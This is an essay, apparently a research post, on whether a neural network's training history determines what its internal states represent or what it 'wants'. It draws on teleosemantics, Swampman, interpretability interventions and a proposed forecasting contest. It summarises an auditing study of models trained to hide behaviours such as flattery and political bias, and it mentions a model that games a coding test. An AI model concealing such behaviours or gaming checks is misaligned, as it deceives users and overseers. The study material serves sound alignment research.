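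Other replies questioned whether researchers need a standard of error. One commenter argued that research on network internals studies what a state does, so a detector that responds to horses and some cows is not a problem if researchers know this and know what the network does next. Another warned that the researcher's tool may be at fault, or that later layers may correct a detector's mistakes.

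### Separating the features by intervention

Researchers can often determine what an internal state responds to without appealing to the network's training history. They can move the coin and see whether the activation follows it, then edit the activation and see where the agent goes. Mini and colleagues did both with the cheese. The 11 channels still followed the cheese when it was outside the corner, so "the corner" is a poor description of what they track. This seems a good answer to the question of which of those two features the channels represent.

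These experiments can distinguish only between features that someone thought to separate. Moving the cheese doesn't show whether the channels track cheese, yellow things or any small object. For the agents trained to find a yellow line, the relevant feature was sometimes how the line appeared in the green component of the image, which few people would have listed as a possible goal.

Interventions may also fail to generalize. In the bracket networks, disabling a head had an effect on familiar strings that was only weakly related to its effect on new ones. Some methods also find structure too easily. *Position* (2026) notes that two popular tools give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights, and recommends comparing a trained network with its untrained starting point.

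When Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 in the maze network, the agent walked to an empty square. The edit may have made the network register cheese there, or it may have worked more like an instruction to go there. These would often lead to the same moves in an agent that goes to cheese. The state could also both represent cheese at the square and direct the agent to it, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. Subtracting the cheese's effect resembled hiding the cheese, which suggests that these edits change something closer to a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it.

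The researchers found what is best described as a disposition to head for the place where certain channels are most active, especially if that place is near the agent's usual route to the corner. This is more than a reflex, because the agent has to make different moves in different mazes to get there, and such flexibility is part of what people mean by a goal. But a desire also has a condition that must be met to satisfy it. When the agent arrived at the empty square, it failed if it wanted cheese but succeeded if it wanted to reach the marked place. We can't tell from the edit which it wanted, because the agent would take the same path in both cases.

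## Does the training history add anything once the network itself is known?

To work out what a network will do next, a computer needs the network's weights, the program that runs them, the current input, and anything the network has stored from earlier steps, such as the conversation so far. It doesn't need a record of training. If the network chooses partly at random, these facts still fix the probability of each choice. Taking the program as given, we can write this as

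P(output | weights, input, stored state, history) = P(output | weights, input, stored state).

Once we know a network's weights, input and stored state, learning its training history doesn't change the probability of any output, because the history can affect what the network does now only through the weights and stored state. In statistical terms, the weights, input and stored state screen off the history from the output. This also holds for an agent that keeps learning after its release, as long as we use its weights at the moment of choice.

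Suppose that developers train a CoinRun agent and save its weights in a file, and a faulty machine fills another file with random digits that happen to match the first exactly. Both networks will run past the coin when it is moved, and no test of their behaviour or study of their internals could tell them apart. Yet on a benefit-based theory, the trained network wants the coin and the accidental one wants nothing.

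### Swampman

Donald Davidson described a human version of the accidental network in 1987. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, randomly colliding particles happen to form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman didn't evolve and has never learned anything, so on a teleosemantic theory none of his thoughts is about anything, he has no true or false beliefs, and nothing would count as satisfying his desires.

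Many people find this absurd. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car. The needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the level of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we may want to call it broken. Other defenders compare content with water. A liquid that looked like water but had a different chemical makeup wouldn't be water, and Swampman might likewise only seem to have beliefs. The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes Papineau's version of this defence, on which a theory of content has to fit the world as it is, not every imaginable case.

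That defence is weaker for networks because developers could deliberately produce identical weights from different histories, as in the earlier case of two training programs, one rewarding the coin and the other the spot beside the wall.

Fodor argued that because scientists look for causal explanations, they should classify things by their causal powers, meaning what those things can bring about. Swampman's inner states have the same causal powers as Davidson's, so he concluded that psychology should classify them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biologists often classify by history. They count a failed kidney as a kidney, even though Swampman's kidney-like organ would do the job better. Whether psychology should also classify by history depends on whether it needs a notion of content that allows for error, and whether such a notion has to involve history.

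Fodor seems to be right for the narrower purpose of predicting what a network will do. Putting two identical networks in different categories can't improve a prediction about either.

### Explaining workings by origins

Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, criticizes a related mistake, the phylogeny fallacy, which is using facts about how a population evolved to answer a question about how an individual works or develops. For example, natural selection can explain why hearts that pump became common, but not how heart muscle cells contract.

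Rama argues that teleosemantics leaves a gap of this kind. Besides explaining why a state has one content rather than another, teleosemanticists need to explain what about a creature in the present makes its states represent anything at all. Natural selection can't be the answer, since it also produced human hands, which don't represent anything. And when one animal makes a mistake that another avoids, something different happened inside the first animal at that moment. Rama notes that the philosopher Mark Bickhard similarly concluded that the history these theories cite has no causal role in the individual.

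Rama argues that these theories have a gap they can fill only by committing the fallacy, not that every such theory commits it. The argument also concerns selection in populations, whereas training changes a single network, so a theory based on individual learning, like Dretske's, doesn't mix the population and individual levels in the same way.

Training shaped every part of a CoinRun agent, including the parts that only detect obstacles, so we can't tell whether a part has anything to do with a goal just from knowing that training shaped it. A developer who wants to know how the agent decides when to jump also learns little from knowing that jumping led to reward.

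### History as evidence

The screening-off argument assumes that we know the weights and can work out what follows from them. Developers have the weights, but nobody can tell what the agent will pursue by looking through billions of numbers, so the training history can still be informative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level run past it when it is placed elsewhere, compared with 10% of agents trained with coins in many places. A developer who has an agent of unknown origin, and thinks the two kinds of training equally likely, should put the chance that it runs past the coin at 50%. A record of its training would change that to 90% or 10%. If the developer then ran the agent on the level in question, they would see whether it runs past the coin, and the record would add no further information about what it does there.

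Current methods of reading weights are far from replacing the training history. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that a language model without tools could read raw weights only in networks with about 1,000 weights. With a calculator, it managed networks of up to 38,401 weights, but it did just as well when it saw only a network's predictions. *Weight Oracles* (2026) fine-tunes language models to read weights, and according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), these models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on held-out tests. Simulating a network's outputs is different from identifying a goal that explains them.

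Tools that read activations have also had limited success. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, but it used no information from inside the network. It had another model write many openings for the Llama model to continue.

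How much the internal tools helped depended on how the model had been trained. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. For these models, five tools that read or altered activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had received the stronger kind, the tools slightly lowered the investigator's success rate.

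In one case, the investigator succeeded by recovering a piece of the training history. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, which the investigator rarely noticed in conversation. When a tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that these invented users reflected the models' training data. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. The weights already contained the clue, but a developer with the training data could have found it by reading the data.

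This is a good argument for keeping training records, but it doesn't show that the training history determines the network's goals. The history is useful in the way a patient's medical history is useful to a doctor who can't see the tumour, and it should become less useful as methods of examining networks improve.

### Why the network is wired as it is

Dretske thought that history explains why a trigger leads to a particular behaviour, while the trigger explains why the behaviour occurs on a given occasion. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains that Dretske called the first a structuring cause and the second a triggering cause. In Dretske's example, a bird sees a red pellet, and the state of its visual system triggers a peck. The structuring cause is the past connection between that state and good-tasting pellets, through which the bird learned to peck when in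 that state.

Screening off is compatible with structuring causes. The equation is about the output once the weights are given, whereas a structuring cause explains why the network has those weights. That explanation can help developers decide what to change in the next training run. For example, CoinRun agents run right because running right always led to the coin during training, and placing the coin at random in 2% of levels helped.

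History can also help explain why past behaviour succeeded. In the conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Davidson and Swampman can each find their way around Davidson's house partly because their brains contain an accurate model of it. Davidson's model is accurate because the house shaped it, whereas the accuracy of Swampman's is a fluke. On the paper's account, Swampman still has a "pragmatic" sort of content, which we assign because it helps us describe what he does.

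The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives history a similar role. Buckner describes Shea's theory as looking for the best explanation of how past behaviour became stable. In a passage that Rama quotes, Shea says that without history we would face "the mystery of teleological causation", because we would be explaining a cause by the kind of effect it tends to have. The mystery disappears if past effects of that kind led to the cause being there now. This suits CoinRun well, since the trained agent kept earning points over 200 million steps because running right kept reaching the coin and training reinforced what worked. The accidental network might do equally well on the same levels, but we could only say that it had the right weights by luck.

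So the training history explains how the agent came to succeed, which the weights leave unexplained. But developers want to know what the agent will do when the conditions for that success disappear. For example, the agent runs past the coin even though the coin is part of the best explanation of why it runs to the right.

It is also hard to tell, on Dretske's account, which feature did the structuring. On his early, strict notion, an inner state indicates a feature only if the feature is always present when the state occurs. Buckner objects that learning is almost never that reliable. If we relax the requirement, many features correlate with the state to some degree, and it becomes unclear which one the state is about. Training in CoinRun met the strict standard, or came close, because the coin and the wall were always together. But a state that occurred only near the end of a level would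 then have indicated both the coin and the wall.

### A standard of success

A follower of Millikan can accept the screening-off argument and still deny that it matters. On this view, saying that a network wants the coin specifies what counts as success or failure in its behaviour, rather than predicting what the network will do.

Buckner points out that scientists treat claims about representation unusually, in that a failed prediction doesn't automatically refute a claim about content. If an electron failed to attract a positively charged particle, this would count against the theory that electrons have negative charge, and nobody would say that the electron had made a mistake. But if someone takes a wax apple for a real one, we don't conclude that their concept of an apple was also about wax fruit.

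A historical theorist can say that the trained agent makes a mistake when it runs past the coin, but that the accidental network makes none when it does the same, just as nothing is wrong with the fuel gauge in Dretske's accidental car. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in whether they are making mistakes. This isn't a problem for a theorist who wants only a standard for what counts as a mistake.

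But developers may not want to use the standard set by training history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that teleosemanticists regard functions as purely descriptive. The fact that a heart has the function of pumping doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. Developers already have their own standard, which is what they intended the agent to do. In CoinRun the two standards agree, because the program rewarded what the developers wanted. But if a model learns to end a coding test before any checks run, and training rewards it for doing so, this cheating is a success by the standard of its training history even though the developers consider it a failure.

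Defending the theory this way means no longer claiming that it predicts behaviour. The theory may still be enough for a philosopher who wants to know how a physical thing can be wrong about anything.

### What further learning would correct

Buckner proposes to keep both error and prediction by basing a state's content on where learning is heading. Some systems constantly predict what they will sense next, compare the prediction with what arrives, and adjust themselves when it is wrong. If a creature that learns this way sees a plastic decoy and enters the state it normally enters around ducks, it expects quacking and feathers. When the decoy stays silent, the creature has evidence of a mistake without being told, and it may give more weight to quacking in future.

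Over time, these adjustments settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, as the features of real ducks do. A state is therefore roughly about whichever property in the creature's environment it would probably come to track better if the creature's own error correction changed it. For example, Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty". On Buckner's theory this was a mistake, because she was very likely to learn to tell cats from tigers, and so her concept was already about cats. Her past abilities suggest instead that the concept covered both, since she had never been able to tell them apart.

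The theory still relies partly on history. The creature detects its error through simpler states, such as those for quacking and feathers, and Buckner allows these to get their content from evolution or simple conditioning. An animal that can't correct itself has only this simpler kind of content. If frogs keep snapping at pellets however often they get nothing to eat, we shouldn't say that their state is about flies.

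A claim about forward-looking content leads to predictions, including about how a creature will respond to evidence of its mistakes. Buckner's main example is an experiment on ravens, which hide food and guard it more carefully when other ravens can see them. Researchers had long disagreed about whether ravens understand seeing or merely react to the direction of another bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole to find food that a person had hidden. Later, the ravens hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as if another bird were watching, although they had never hidden food near a peephole before and there was no gaze to react to. Buckner argues that only the claim that ravens represent seeing could have led researchers to expect this, but some researchers remain unconvinced.

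### An agent that no longer learns

Developers often stop training before they release an agent, and the weights then stay fixed. Buckner defines forward-looking content as what a state would come to track "if it is revised at all", so a state can have such content even if it is never revised. But the agent must be able to revise it. If an agent is built so that it cannot improve even after clear evidence of error, Buckner does not credit it with distinctions beyond those it could make at best. A CoinRun agent with frozen weights could jump against the wall forever without learning anything. Taken by itself, then, it resembles the frog and has no forward-looking content.

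We could instead count the training program as part of the agent and ask what would happen if training resumed. The answer would depend on the levels used. If the coin were always beside the wall, the agent would make no mistakes that pushed it to distinguish the two. Buckner expects the agent not to tell them apart, because a network with limited capacity tends to merge features that predict the same things. William James similarly doubted in 1890 that we would distinguish cold from wetness if all cold things were wet. If training resumed with coins in many places, the agent would probably come to track the coin. The same frozen weights would therefore have different contents depending on which levels we imagined.

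It's also unclear whether reward training is the kind of learning Buckner's theory requires. Buckner excludes systems that need an outside signal to determine whether they got the right answer, because the programmer who supplies the signal has then done the work the theory is supposed to explain. CoinRun's points come from an outside program. The agent's critic does correct its own predictions, but it predicts reward, not what the agent will see. Language models learn to predict text from the text itself, which is closer to what Buckner describes. A model that detects a mistake and corrects it later in the same conversation changes its stored state but not its weights. Buckner doesn't discuss this case, but it might count as a limited kind of revision.

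*Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that Swampman's thoughts might mean nothing at first but acquire meaning as he looks around and his brain begins to correct them. Representations in the accidental CoinRun network could acquire meaning this way only if someone started training it.

Buckner's theory may be the most useful of the four replies to developers, because it gives them a reason to find out how an agent responds when it is wrong. But it doesn't restore the role of training history. If the trained network and the accidental one had the same learning program and environment, further learning would change them in the same way, so their forward-looking contents would match, except where those contents depend on simpler ones that come from history.

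### Facts about training and claims about content

One claim is that facts about training help developers predict what an agent will do. A separate claim, easily confused with the first, is that a historical theory's account of what the agent wants adds something to those facts.

There is plenty of evidence that training history helps predict how a model will behave. Developers can make useful predictions without a theory of content if they know that the coin never moved, or that a model learned from poisoned fish recipes. They can also use the behavioural selection model to infer what an AI system may be motivated to do from what training rewards, without assuming that training history fixes what its motivations are about.

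The second claim faces a problem of its own. If a theory derives content from history, anyone who knows the history and the theory can work out the content. For an ideal reasoner,

P(output | history, content) = P(output | history).

Once the weights are known, the training history adds no information about the network's behaviour. Content ascribed on the basis of that history adds none either, because it can't contain information about the agent that the history lacks.

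Ascribing content to the network could still help a reasoner who isn't ideal. A training run may involve millions of games, and "it wants keys" might summarize what matters in them. A good summary can improve a forecast even though it adds no information to the full record, and a bad one can make the forecast worse. Researchers could test whether ascriptions of content are good summaries.

### A forecasting contest

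Researchers could choose several tasks in which two features always appear together, such as CoinRun, Keys and Chests, and the yellow line, and train 100 agents on each task with different random seeds. Forecasters (people or language models) would then estimate how likely each agent is to choose each feature when the two no longer appear together.

All the forecasters would get the reward program and a description of the training situations. Some would also learn about inductive biases, including how easily the network extracts each feature and how agents trained with other seeds behaved. Another group would get all of this plus readings of the agent's activations in its training levels. A final group would also get a sentence stating what the agent wants. The writer of that sentence would have to derive it from a stated theory before anyone tested the agents, since otherwise the writer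 might simply describe their behaviour. The writer would see only the reward history when applying a benefit-based theory, but would also need the readings from inside the network for a response-based one.

Adding the sentence last could hide its effect if the activations already contain the same information. Some forecasters should get only the reward history and the sentence. Others should get an equally long summary of training that omits what the agent wants, to check whether any benefit comes merely from having a summary. A last group should get the activations without any history.

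A simple way to score a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster reads "this agent wants the coin" and raises the probability that it will stop for the coin from 50% to 90%. Each time an agent runs past the coin, the forecaster scores 0.81 instead of 0.25.

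| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The sentence about what the agent wants improves forecasts more than a neutral summary does | Historical content helps people predict behaviour |
| The sentence and the neutral summary help equally | Forecasters benefit from a summary, with or without content |
| The sentence makes no difference or does harm | Historical content is at most a standard of success |
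| Forecasters who have the activations do equally well without the history | The network's internals have made the history unnecessary in practice |
| Forecasters who have the activations do worse without the history | The history is still useful evidence |

Nobody seems to have run this comparison, but some studies come close to parts of it. When Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the side effects of fine-tuning, they sometimes told it to assume a theory of what training does. One theory was that training settles on the simplest feature that fits the examples. Another was that the model infers a hidden persona, policy or value from the examples and applies it everywhere, which is fairly close to ascribing content to the model. No theory led to clearly better forecasts than letting Claude reason as it liked.

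Hunter and colleagues did better with a much cruder forecast. They averaged the side effects of training the same model on other traits and predicted the same again, whatever the new training was for. These predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the results, compared with about 0.35 at most for Claude's. Forecasters may therefore gain more from a few measurements than from an account of what the training was meant to do. But the study used only one random seed for each run, and it gave Claude general theories rather than a statement of a particular model's goals, so it doesn't show that such a statement would be useless.

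*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested something like inferring a network's internals from its behaviour. The researchers collected surprising responses from language models and looked for prompt changes that would alter those responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two variables were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. A forecasting model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original exchange and estimated whether a proposed change would make a large difference.

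Some forecasters could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the tools improved the forecasts for either of the two models that Karvonen and colleagues studied in most detail. The descriptions usually included both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. For one tool, they found such a claim in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. They let forecasters read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment itself. The forecasting contest would need the same rule.

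They also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reports that a model trained to forecast another model's behaviour did better than frontier models without this training, even on a kind of question left out of its training. The contest should therefore include a forecaster trained on the behaviour of other agents. If a sentence about what an agent wants helps only untrained forecasters, it will matter less to developers who can train a forecaster.
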